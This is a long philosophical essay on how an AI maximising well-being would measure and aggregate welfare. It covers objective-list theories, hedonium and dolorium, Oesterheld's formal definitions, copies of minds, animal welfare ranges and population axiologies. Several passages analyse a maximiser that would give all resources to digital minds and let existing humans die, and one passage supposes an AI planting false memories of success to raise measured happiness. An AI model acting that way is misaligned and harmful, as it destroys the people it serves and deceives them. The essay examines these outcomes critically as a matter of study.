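According to objective-list theories, several things are good for a person, and at least some of them are good whatever the person thinks or feels about them. The lists commonly include pleasure, knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. According to theories of flourishing, which go back to Aristotle, a being does well by exercising the characteristic capacities of its kind, or by fulfilling its telos, the purpose that belongs to its nature.

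These theories fit the cases above quite well. Life A contains friendship and knowledge that life B lacks, and no proposed list includes counting grass. They can also explain why replacing a worthless desire with a worthwhile one may be good for you, even if you end up no more satisfied.

Objective list theories are least convincing when they count something as good for a person who does not care about it or enjoy it. A committed hermit may deny that friends would do any good at all, and it is hard to believe that achievements could give a thoroughly miserable person a wonderful life. Pummer makes the problem more precise. Many people would agree that if a life contains no pleasure and at least some large amount of pain, P, there is a limit to how good it can be, however much knowledge and friendship it also contains. Suppose there is no such limit for lives with less pain than P. Now take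 two lives without pleasure that are identical except that one contains exactly P and the other slightly less, and add the same amount of knowledge and friendship to both. With a large enough addition, the life with slightly less pain becomes as good as you like while the other stays below the limit, so a tiny difference in pain can make an unlimited difference to how good a life is.

Pummer finds this very hard to believe and counts it as an argument for hedonism. A defender of the list could say that its other goods count without limit only when they come with enough enjoyment, but Pummer shows that requiring a minimum amount of enjoyment leads to the same sort of jump. Saying that P is vague may not help either, because on a leading theory of vagueness there is still a jump somewhere, even if there is no fact about exactly where. Such thresholds would matter in practice, because a maximiser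 would have every reason to build lives that only just met them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could also have far more of most of the goods on the list than humans can. Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas hold that the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A digital "super-achiever" could pursue such plans for ever without getting tired or distracted. A mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, and so never do anything wrong. Friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and an AI could combine these in whatever form gave the most friendship for the least computation.

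Flourishing may be harder to multiply, since it is unclear what it would mean to fulfil one's nature a thousand times over. But if a digital mind's telos can come from its creator's intentions, which Shulman and Bostrom consider possible, an AI could create beings whose nature is very easy to fulfil, just as it could create beings whose preferences are very easy to satisfy. A theory that tied well-being specifically to *human* nature would avoid this problem, but it could not be used to judge how well an animal's life goes.

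### Copying, cost, speed and size

The remaining four paths concern the economics of running minds. The first is reproduction. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a digital mind at once, and the copy is an adult, whereas humans need nine months to produce what Shulman and Bostrom call "a drooling baby". Digital minds would also have a lower cost of living, since they need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

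They could also think faster. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Its well-being presumably depends on the time it experiences rather than calendar time. Running a mind at double speed takes about twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology, so a maximiser could produce just as much well-being by running two minds at normal speed. Speed matters more to people who care about particular individuals, because it lets a mind that already exists buy much more life for itself.

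The last path is size. Minds could range from something like an insect's, or even a thermostat's if that counts as a mind, up to one with more computing power than the whole of humanity. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether welfare or cost rises faster as minds get bigger. Suppose an AI has a million units of resources, a mind of size s costs s units, and its welfare is s raised to some power a:

| Power a | A million minds of size 1 | One mind of size 1,000,000 |
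|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (welfare rises more slowly than cost) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 (they rise together) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 (welfare rises faster than cost) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

If welfare grows more slowly than the size of a mind, the AI should build huge numbers of the smallest minds that have any welfare, and insects may already have far more welfare in total than humans. If welfare grows faster than size, the AI should put everything into one giant mind. Human-sized minds are best only if the relationship between welfare and size changes at about our size, for example because much smaller minds feel nothing. That would be a remarkable coincidence, although less surprising on a theory that defines well-being in terms of human nature.

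Even if human size were ideal, the human design probably would not be. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual images, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else and matter just as much. An AI could leave such parts out. Shulman and Bostrom admit that answering the question requires specific theories of consciousness, and many of these seem to allow extremely small conscious systems. Their argument doesn't identify the best size, but it makes it unlikely that evolution happened to produce it.

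### Why a linear goal leaves no room for a mixture

Perhaps the AI could make some hedonium and leave plenty of room for people. But a goal that simply adds up welfare does not allow this if one kind of being is more efficient than the others. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of resources. A human life costs 100 units and yields 50 units of well-being, and a digital mind costs 1 and yields 5. If the AI supports *h* humans and spends the rest on digital minds, the total is

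50h + 5 × (1,000 − 100h) = 5,000 − 450h

The total is 500 with ten humans and no digital minds, and 5,000 with no humans. Each human adds 50 units but uses resources that could have produced 500, so every human the AI keeps lowers the total by 450, and the total is highest with none.

The same holds for any number of types. Maximising well-being means giving all the resources to the type that produces the most well-being per unit of resources. In this example that is the digital minds, at 5, compared with 0.5 for the humans. A mixture is equally good only if two or more types tie exactly for the highest ratio.

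Even if it is uncertain whether digital minds feel anything, maximising expected well-being still gives all the resources to one group rather than to a mixture. If the probability that digital minds feel anything is *p*, their expected yield is 5*p* per unit of resources, compared with 0.5 for humans. All the resources therefore go to digital minds if *p* is above 10 per cent, and to humans if it is below.

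The result depends on constant returns, meaning that the thousandth digital mind takes as many resources to create and adds as much well-being as the first. That seems reasonable for software, since an AI can keep copying the best design. It fails if humans are useful for making digital minds, or if some resources suit only humans. It can also fail if the aggregation rule gives less credit for each extra copy of the same life.

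This is why existing people would probably die in Bostrom's hedonium scenario. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion for a world in which super-beneficiaries already exist. They write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we ought to hand over all our resources and "let humanity perish" once we are no longer useful. The conclusion does not depend on hedonism. Whether the goal favours beings that are blissful, easily pleased or constantly achieving things, those beings are very unlikely to be us. Reserving resources for humans, such as the Milky Way in Bostrom's compromise, has to be justified by some principle other than maximising well-being.

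### When mild pleasures win

Even under hedonism, the most efficient pleasure may not be the most intense. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers robots that copy themselves and spread through space, turning planets into hedonium. If each further improvement in experience takes more resources than the one before, as Trammell assumes, the robots would do better to give each planet mediocre experiences and move on than to perfect every planet before leaving.

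An invented example shows why. Reaching a new planet takes 1 unit of work, raising it to intensity *q* takes another q² units, and the planet then yields *q* units of welfare. The robots can do 10,100 units of work. At intensity 10, each planet takes 101 units of work, so they can convert 100 planets, for a total of 1,000 units of welfare. At intensity 1, each planet takes 2 units of work, so they can convert 5,050 planets, for a total of 5,050 units of welfare.

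This reverses when spreading out has diminishing returns, which Trammell expects if time is limited. A planet the robots reach shortly before the end has little time to yield anything, so their work would do more good on planets they already have. A shortage of planets has the same effect. If only 100 are within reach, intensity 1 yields 100 units in total, while intensity 10 still yields 1,000.

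If the standard model of cosmology is right, the accessible region is finite, but whether that favours intense experiences depends on what runs out first. If the AI runs out of places while it still has usable energy to spare, it should make the experiences in those places more intense. If energy is the limit, and intense pleasures use more energy per unit of pleasure, the AI could run mild experiences for longer instead. Either way, the growing amount of resources needed for each further increase in intensity changes what the AI makes out of a planet, but gives it no reason to leave the planet's inhabitants in place.

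### Pain, pleasure and energy

An AI that really maximised well-being would have no wish for dolorium, the opposite of hedonium: matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy. Another civilisation might make some out of cruelty or as a threat, and so might an AI whose goal had the wrong sign. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Reflective Disequilibrium, 2012), Carl Shulman argues that for a hedonistic utilitarian these two substances would decide almost the whole value of a colonised galaxy. Life on Earth would be negligible in comparison. The net value would be

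H × energy spent on hedonium − D × energy spent on dolorium

where H is the pleasure that a joule of energy produces in hedonium and D is the pain that a joule produces in dolorium. Shulman's default expectation is that H equals D. Both pleasure and pain may need connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and these should cost about the same in either case. If agony now seems much stronger than any pleasure, evolution is responsible, and its reasons do not apply to hardware that somebody has set to maximum.

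Shulman concludes that the future looks good for this kind of utilitarian, because it only has to contain moderately more hedonium than dolorium. If 60 per cent of the energy goes to hedonium and 40 per cent to dolorium, and each unit of energy produces as much pleasure as pain, the balance is 60 − 40 = 20. But if a unit of energy produced twice as much pain as pleasure, the same split would give 60 − 80 = −20, and the galaxy would be worse than an empty one.

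The commenter Gwern objected that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves and pleasure is not, and that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved bodies, in which damage is local and easy to detect, and that artificial minds need not copy them. Another commenter suggested that hedonium and dolorium might increase together, since rivals have most to gain from threatening torture when someone powerful cares about happiness. Shulman asked whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

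Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim is clear enough to assess. We can't say whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride until we know what a unit of each is, and Knutsson thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference the subject can notice. But it is hard to say what that would mean for hardware, and a machine that maximised the number of noticeable differences might not seem to us to feel anything very extreme.

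Knutsson also points out that H and D measure total amounts per joule, not intensity. The best hardware might produce many weak pleasures at once instead of one overwhelming pleasure, and pain could still reach greater extremes than pleasure even if H equals D. H and D also leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, and pain machines may be easier to make.

These objections seem right about Shulman's equation. The lack of a unit is also a problem for hedonism as a goal, because an AI cannot look for the most pleasure per joule until someone settles what counts as more pleasure. But Shulman's point about evolution still holds. The strength of human pain compared with human pleasure is poor evidence about what engineered minds could feel.

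### Whether hedonium would be worth making

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that a pleasure-maximising future would probably contain nothing like the lives usually pictured by people who like the idea of a universe full of happiness. At present, the only way to make more pleasure is to improve the lives of beings that remember, plan and learn. With better technology, it might take fewer resources to simulate the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal and run it in a loop, without the years of courtship that led up to it.

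Simulating social relationships may also take too much computation. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, their minds must contain 999,000 models of other people in total. A thousand people who each live alone, like Robinson Crusoe, need to model only trees and rocks. Perhaps the best ratio of pleasure to computation would come from one excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold over and over. The essay's conclusion is that if you would not want to fill the universe with that butterfly, you never fundamentally cared about pleasure. Pleasure was a good proxy for happy lives while only living things could feel it.

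A hedonist might answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require beliefs, plans and a sense of oneself over time, so hedonium would have to consist of something like lives. The essay replies with an analogy. Suppose someone thinks that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that we should not pursue it in a world where it no longer tracked welfare. That person does not really think GDP is fundamental, even if it always tracks welfare in practice. A hedonist could also count only the pleasure that belongs to a life. This answers the butterfly example, but it suggests that something about lives matters besides the pleasure in them, and it might exclude some real animals.

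Defenders of hedonium think the reluctance comes from a failure of imagination. A passage in Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) observes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or makes them lose their sense of who they are. It suggests that no one would want utilitronium to stop either, since it would presumably feel more sublime. The word "hedonium" may also mislead, because it sounds like a building material and draws attention to how the stuff looks from outside.

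Similarly, if variety is good only because it keeps us interested, a mind that never loses interest does not need it. Someone who pictures a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in perfect bliss probably imagines getting bored, but there is no boredom in the example.

This probably explains some of the resistance. We are bad at imagining pleasures we have never had, and we often picture what a visitor would see, which is rows of machines. But it cannot explain why people prefer life A to life B, because the two lives feel exactly the same and there is no extra pleasure to overlook. People might still be wrong to prefer A, but they would have to be wrong about what matters.

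A maximiser could still make hedonium even if it valued hedonium less than a happy life. Suppose pleasure in a loop is worth a hundredth as much as the same pleasure in a life. A maximiser with a linear goal will still choose the loop if it takes less than a hundredth of the resources, and with a good enough computer it might take a millionth. Ruling out hedonium requires holding either that pleasure outside a life is worth nothing, or that a billion repetitions of a moment are not worth a billion times as much as one.

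## Measuring well-being in beings of any kind

In the formula for the goal, *w* stands for the welfare of each being. Theories of well-being define welfare in words, which is enough for people because they already know how to recognise a toothache or a wish. A machine that rearranges matter needs a rule that takes a physical description of a region of space, down to the particles if necessary, and returns a number for the welfare of whoever is in it. The rule has to identify pleasures, preferences and people from that description, because the laws of physics don't refer to them.

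Economists have had exact formulas for utilitarianism for decades, but these take as given a list of agents and a utility function for each, which scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. This works for a board game, where the players are separate from the board and the rules define winning. Real agents are made of the same stuff as everything around them, so someone first has to determine which pieces of matter are agents and what each of them wants. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tried to answer both questions with a single formula.

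### Finding preferences in a grid of cells

Oesterheld replaces real physics with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few values and change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are either on or off, yet they form patterns that travel, collide and build other patterns. Agents in such a grid have no familiar features such as faces, so we can identify them only by applying the definition.

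1. A history, h, is the complete record of the grid's values at every time step. A utility function, u, gives a number to each possible history.
2. Any finite set of cells, together with their values, is a structure. Every structure at every time step is a possible agent, including patches of empty grid.
3. For each structure and each utility function, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence) gives the probability that the structure's goal is to maximise that function.
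4. A structure's welfare is the average score of the actual history on all the utility functions, weighted by those probabilities. Adding up the welfare of all structures at all time steps gives the value of the history.

If str@i means that structure str exists at time step i, the formulas are

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) ÷ P(str@i)

U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), over all utility functions u

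Value of h = Σ U(str@i), over all structures and all time steps

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe in a programming language. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a hypothetical, roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure there. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a thing does by treating it as a rational agent. A structure then has a goal to the extent that it looks like something an agent with that goal would have chosen.

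Here is an invented example. A block of cells next to a lamp could hold any of 1,000 structures, and 20 of them would keep the lamp lit. The block holds one of those 20. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the chooser wanted the lamp lit (prior probability 0.2) or did not care about anything (0.8). Someone who wanted light would pick this structure with probability 1/20, and someone indifferent with probability 1/1,000. The probability that the structure "wants" the lamp lit is then

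(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8) = 0.93

If a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0, the structure's welfare is 0.93 when the lamp stays lit and 0 when it goes out. But if 500 of the 1,000 structures would have kept the lamp lit, the probability falls to a third. This matches common sense, because we don't infer that something wants to increase entropy when almost everything increases it.

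A rock would get a high probability only for utility functions that score all histories the same, so the rock would not affect any decision. Oesterheld therefore needs no separate test for life, consciousness or personhood, which are all very hard to define for a grid of cells.

Oesterheld acknowledges several limits. No computer could calculate the total, because it covers every possible structure and utility function and the preference for simple goals is incomputable. Applying it to our universe would require translating it into real physics and having complete information about every particle. It also needs an exact account of rational choice, which decision theorists still disagree about. The sum can be infinite, or depend on the order in which its terms are added. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might also outweigh everyone else, which is hard to check when nobody can compute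 the total.

The last worry seems the most serious, and overlapping structures make it worse. A pattern of 1,000 cells contains 1,000 smaller patterns that each leave out one cell. Most of these would presumably appear to want nearly the same things, yet the formula counts them all. Real computers raise a similar difficulty. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the same hardware and software may serve many roles, and that it can be hard to tell where one moral patient (a being whose interests matter) ends and another begins.

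### Happiness as believing that you have what you want

The formula above measures whether preferences are in fact satisfied, whatever their owner thinks. In a 2018 sequel, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, changes one term to get a kind of hedonism, on which an agent is happy to the extent that it believes its preferences are satisfied:

H(a@i) = Σ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

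E[u(h) | a] replaces the actual score u(h). It is the score someone could expect after examining only the agent's physical state. A brain in a certain state counts as believing a fact if brains in that state usually occur in worlds where the fact is true.

Suppose the mother who wrongly believes that her child is dead wants only for the child to be alive, which is worth 1, and that memories like hers are mistaken 5 per cent of the time. Her welfare is 1 on the first formula and 0.05 on the second. Oesterheld's example is Anna, who cares about the environment and has spent years reading reports, visiting the Arctic and talking to experts. If her memories indicate that the environment is in a bad state, she counts as unhappy on the second formula.

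The formula often gets beliefs wrong, though. A brain's physical state may contain evidence that its owner could never retrieve. People also misjudge the evidence they have. Bob knows that accident statistics imply a 0.01 per cent chance that he will die in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs the same weight as new ones, whereas winning the lottery is thrilling at first and matters much less a few years later. Counting only recent changes in belief might fix this, but it requires a way to tell which earlier agent is the same as the present one.

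Hedonists who think of pleasure as a raw feeling would also reject the target. It is unclear, too, how the formula treats deception. An AI could try to raise H with little effort by giving everyone false memories of success. But if the calculation includes worlds in which AIs do this, such memories are weaker evidence of success, and the formula might not count those who have them as happy, even though they feel sure that all is well.

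### Whether an isolated mind can be happy about anything

Whether a physical state amounts to a belief may depend on what usually surrounds it. This is a problem for hedonium, which would consist of tiny minds cut off from everything else. The EA Forum's entry on hedonium lists an essay on the subject, Stuart Armstrong's *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015).

Armstrong starts with a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats internally that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the unchanged program would be reporting ultimate suffering, so the label cannot make it happy. The philosopher John Searle used a related argument to deny that any program could understand anything merely by following rules for manipulating symbols. Armstrong agrees that following rules is not enough but doesn't think brains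 are special. In his view, Napoleon at Waterloo and a simulated Napoleon commanding simulated troops both have thoughts about a battle, because their thoughts track their surroundings and their predictions often come true. A brain that formed by chance in space and happened to go through the same states as Napoleon's for a day would not be thinking about anything.

To check that a state really is happiness, an AI could apply Armstrong's test of whether an outsider who saw only meaningless labels could work out what they must refer to. If the happy moment includes a memory, the system must store, retrieve and use so many memories that the label could only refer to memory, even if the programmer chose the word "spatula". An expectation must sometimes turn out right and sometimes wrong, which is impossible if the AI runs one moment over and over with the same result. A system that passes such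 tests for every part of the experience would be an extremely happy, complex agent in a varied world, and Armstrong would probably not object to a universe full of such agents.

This could change what a maximiser builds. In the earlier example, digital minds yield 5 units of well-being per unit of resources and humans yield 0.5. If giving each digital mind a real world to think about meant it needed 20 times the resources, its yield would fall to 0.25, and the maximiser would create more well-being by supporting humans.

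Critics have replied that having meaningful thoughts and feeling good are different things. A mouse might feel as good as a person while understanding very little, and an AI could produce plenty of real pleasure by stimulating human brains in tanks. Armstrong doubts that such brains would still be human minds if they never used their memories, but they might not need to be human minds to feel pleasure. If pleasure is a raw feeling, it doesn't have to be about anything, and the argument about labels is weak. The argument is much stronger if pleasure involves beliefs and desires, as Heathwood and Oesterheld (in the sequel) suppose, because those must be about something.

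*Mind and Value*, a list of research questions from Oxford's former Global Priorities Institute, asks the more radical question of whether two physically identical systems could differ in what they experience, or in whether they are conscious at all, because of something outside them. Some philosophers think they could. On a strict version of this view, only systems with the right evolutionary history would be conscious, and even a perfect simulation of a happy brain might feel nothing.

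### Copies, clocks, zero points and size

An AI that knew exactly which physical states are pleasant would still have to decide how much pleasure a given piece of hardware contains.

It is unclear whether exact copies of an experience count separately. Suppose a happy moment is worth 5 units and an AI runs a billion identical copies of it. On the view Bostrom calls Duplication, these are a billion separate experiences, so the total might be five billion. On the view he calls Unification, there is only one experience with a billion physical bases, so the total might still be 5. Bostrom defends Duplication in *Quantity of experience* (2006). Torturing someone seems no less bad if an identical brain is already suffering in a distant galaxy. Unification also implies that your brain might stop producing any experience of its own tonight, just because it had entered a series of states that another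 brain went through long ago.

Under Unification, ordinary hedonium would be pointless because identical copies of an experience add no further experience. But this would not necessarily lead an AI to create richer lives. It might make a billion versions of the same moment, with barely noticeable differences between them.

Duplication also makes it hard to count minds. Bostrom imagines a computer running a conscious mind, then splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin layer of insulation. Each half now works independently, so there are two computers and two streams of experience, even though both halves do exactly what the original did. A maximiser could apparently double the happiness in a computer by splitting it this way, and could then repeat the process. If the insulation leaks or the components are unreliable, there seems to be no sharp point at which one mind becomes two,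 and Bostrom concludes that a system could contain a fractional number of minds, such as 0.85.

On desire theories, copies of an AI may not count separately. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that if an AI's welfare depends on its goals and commitments, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests. Deleting the original after the AI has moved to new hardware then need not frustrate any of those interests, at least until the copies start to diverge. If welfare depends on experience instead, each copy may have to count separately.

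A being's total welfare also depends on whether we measure duration in clock time or experienced time. Suppose a digital mind runs at 1,000 times human speed and enjoys a steady pleasure, worth 1 unit per hour, for one hour of clock time. Its welfare is 1 unit if we use clock time and 1,000 units if we use experienced time. Shulman and Bostrom prefer experienced time, and *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* suggests that hummingbirds, which react to some things much faster than we do, may have more moments of consciousness per minute. Oesterheld's sum effectively uses clock time, because it counts an agent once per time step however much the agent thinks in between.

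Measuring how long experiences last by clock time would give a maximiser a bizarre incentive to slow minds down. A mind running at a thousandth of the speed needs only about a thousandth of the hardware, so the AI could run a thousand times as many minds by slowing them all until each had hardly any thoughts in a day. That makes felt duration, or how long an experience seems to last, look like the better measure. However, Mogensen (2023) argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that it determines how good or bad an experience is for someone.

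The total also depends on the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Suppose an AI could create a billion minds that would each score 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the neutral level is 5, creating them lowers the total by a billion. If it is 2, creating them raises the total by two billion. An AI that can create and delete minds therefore has to know the neutral level. If the same beings exist whatever the AI does, moving the neutral level changes every total by the same amount, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

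Surveys of human happiness do not show whether most people's lives are worth living. On one widely used scale, most people rate themselves below the midpoint, but the Global Priorities Institute notes that the midpoint is probably well above the level at which people think a life stops being worth living. Whether farmed chickens or wild cod have lives worth living is even less certain.

The last puzzle is the size of an experience. Trammell's *Experience size* (2024) argues that one experience can contain more welfare than another even if both feel equally intense. Aches in both arms are worse than an ache in one, although the pain in each arm is no sharper. Opening a second eye adds to what you see without shrinking what the first eye saw. A large mind might therefore be capable of more pleasure and pain than a small one.

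The clearest test is surgery that disconnects the brain's hemispheres, which seems to produce two separate streams of experience, one for each side of the body. Suppose both of the patient's arms go into an ice bath. Bob Fischer, who led the research group Rethink Priorities' project on comparing welfare across species, thinks each stream can suffer about 0.99 times as much as the whole person could before surgery, so the bath is about 1.98 times as bad as it would have been then. Trammell thinks each stream is only half as big, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad.

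On Fischer's view, a maximiser could nearly double humanity's happiness by cutting everyone's brain in half. Trammell's answer seems more sensible, since the operation creates no new sensations. But that answer requires a way to measure how big an experience is, and nobody has one for systems as different as a fly and a data centre.

### Why utilities have no common scale

Choices reveal preferences, which may make preferences look easier to measure than feelings, but choices show only the relative strength of one individual's preferences. In standard decision theory, if Ann is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, then tea is halfway between coffee and water for her. Gambles like this fix the relative sizes of all the gaps between her options, but not the unit or the zero point of the scale. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for water, tea and coffee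 fit the same choices as 0, 100 and 200, or 50, 51 and 52.

The scale of Ann's utilities matters only when someone adds them to another being's. Suppose Ann prefers policy X to policy Y by 1 unit and Dot, a digital mind, prefers Y to X by 1 unit, so the policies tie. Dot's utilities multiplied by ten describe her choices just as well, but with those numbers Y wins by 9 units. Oesterheld's formula has the same problem, since a structure that appears to maximise u appears equally to maximise 2u. He leaves the problem open and hopes that applying the same procedure to every structure will be fair enough.

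The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, on certain assumptions, the right way to combine individual utilities is a weighted sum. In the best-known version of the theorem, a fixed group of individuals all rank gambles by expected utility. The social ranking, which says what is better overall, also follows expected utility, and if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the social ranking. Then social utility W must take the form

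W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. A further condition, that the social ranking favours whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, makes all the weights positive.

The condition about indifference means that W can depend only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each individual the average of their two utilities, and it must also give W the average of its two values. Weighted sums have this property, but products of utilities don't. If one outcome gives Ann 4 and Dot 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Dot 4, both products are 0, so their average is 0. But a coin toss between these outcomes gives Ann and Dot an expected utility of 2 each, and the product of those is 4. Some critics reject the assumption behind averaging W, because they think a coin toss can be fairer, and so better, than either outcome.

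As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. It is as compatible with giving Ann a billion times Dot's weight as with the reverse. So it helps an AI only after someone has found a way to compare Ann's well-being with Dot's.

One approach gives every agent an equal say. The simplest method rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Suppose an AI has to set the temperature in a hospital to 20 or 25 degrees. A hundred patients will die unless it chooses 25, but the hospital also has 101 digital thermostats that "prefer" 20. The rescaled utilities add up to 100 for 25 degrees and 101 for 20 degrees, so the AI chooses 20 and the patients die.

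Equal-say methods stop any one being from dominating by claiming enormously strong preferences. But Shulman and Bostrom object that these methods ignore how complex a mind is, as well as the emotions we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. An AI could also manufacture billions of thermostats, each with an equal say. The weights could instead be set by what the parties would agree to in a bargain. That would give thermostats no weight because they have nothing to bargain with, but it would also give none to infants and most animals, for the same reason.

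### Estimating welfare ranges across species

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* is the most detailed recent attempt at a common scale. It covers 11 farmed species and is based on research from May 2021 to October 2022. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an individual can be in. The project assumes hedonism, so it compares feelings instead of preferences, and it counts equal amounts of welfare equally, whatever the species.

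Nobody can directly measure how intense a shrimp's pain is, so researchers at Rethink Priorities looked for indirect evidence. According to different theories, pleasure and pain exist to represent what is good or bad for an animal, to let it compare options, or to help it learn. These theories all suggest a link between the intensity of feelings and the complexity of an animal's thinking, decisions and emotions. *The Welfare Range Table* records what the scientific literature reports about more than 90 relevant traits. The researchers combined this evidence using several models, ran simulations to get a range of estimates, and adjusted them for the chance that the animal is not sentient and for possible differences in how fast it experiences time.

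| Species | Median estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
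| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens describes how intense their feelings can be at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because lifespan matters too. An animal with half our range that lives 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives 80.

Rethink Priorities uses a simplified example to show how to apply the numbers. In it, human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5, and moving a chicken out of a cage improves its life from −2.5 to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5 per cent of the distance from a neutral human life to a good one, so a year outside the cage is worth 0.025 healthy human years. The result also depends on where the zero point lies. If chicken welfare ranged from −9 to 1, the range would still be 10, but the same proportional improvement would be from −4.5 to −2.25,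 which is worth 0.045 healthy human years.

The percentiles for shrimp range from zero to more than the human value, so the medians are very rough. Rethink Priorities calls them placeholders and finds its own ranking of bees above salmon implausible. Studies rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, and emotional traits are among the least studied. The team thinks rejecting hedonism might lower the estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more.

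A deeper objection, from Trammell, is that even if a fly can feel every emotion a human can, and just as intensely, there may be far less of each feeling in a fly. A list of traits would miss this difference, so if Trammell is right, the estimates for small animals could be much too high.

The method may also not work for digital minds. In animals, the traits are evidence of feeling because evolution probably produced both together for similar reasons. An engineer could write software that shows many of the same traits without feeling anything. A maximiser that used the list as its measure of welfare would have a reason to build the devices that needed the fewest resources to score well on it, whether or not they had feelings.

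## Adding up welfare across populations

An AI with a perfect measure of well-being would still need a rule for combining the welfare of different beings. If the same beings exist in every future being compared, adding up their welfare is a natural choice. But an AI that can create minds will nearly always compare futures that contain different beings in different numbers. Philosophers call a theory that ranks such futures a population axiology. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main candidates and finds a serious objection to each.

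### Six rules and five outcomes

Suppose an AI has to rank five outcomes. The same ten people exist in all of them, and everyone else exists in only one. Welfare of 0 is neutral, so a life at 1 is barely worth living and a life at −100 is terrible.

- Small: the ten people have 100 each, and nobody else exists.
- Extended: the ten have 100 each, and 100 more people have 5 each.
- Crowd: the ten and 1,990 more people have 1 each.
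- Mixed: the ten have −100 each, and 5,000 more people have 1 each.
- Hell: the ten have −100 each, and nobody else exists.

In the formulas below, n is the number of people in an outcome and wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i.

| Rule | Value of an outcome | Small | Extended | Crowd | Mixed | Hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Σ wᵢ | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| Average | Σ wᵢ ÷ n | 100 | 13.6 | 1 | 0.8 | −100 |
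| Variable value | f(n) × average | 956 | 912 | 100 | 80 | −956 |
| Critical level | Σ (wᵢ − 10) | 900 | 400 | −18,000 | −46,100 | −1,100 |
| Prioritarian | Σ g(wᵢ) | 750 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| Person-affecting | Σ wᵢ, counting only people who exist in every outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The function f rises with the number of people but levels off. The table uses Yew-Kwang Ng's version, f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, with k = 0.99, so f never exceeds 100. A new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds the critical level of 10. The prioritarian function g gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Here it counts welfare above 50 at half weight and welfare below zero at double weight.

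The total view ranks Mixed first, because 5,000 lives at welfare 1 outweigh ten lives at −100. Prioritarianism also ranks Mixed first, even though it doubles the weight of the suffering.

The average view ranks Small first, but it also has the odd implication that adding one person in torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. If one person at −100 joins the ten in Small, the average falls to about 82. If 100 people at 5 join instead, it falls to about 14. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this implication the Sadistic Conclusion.

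Variable-value rules are meant to behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. Like the average view, they can imply that adding an unhappy life is better than adding happy ones. Arrhenius applies Ng's formula, with k = 0.9, to a world of one person with welfare 100. Adding two people with welfare 1 brings the world's value to about 92, while adding one person with welfare −1 brings it to about 94.

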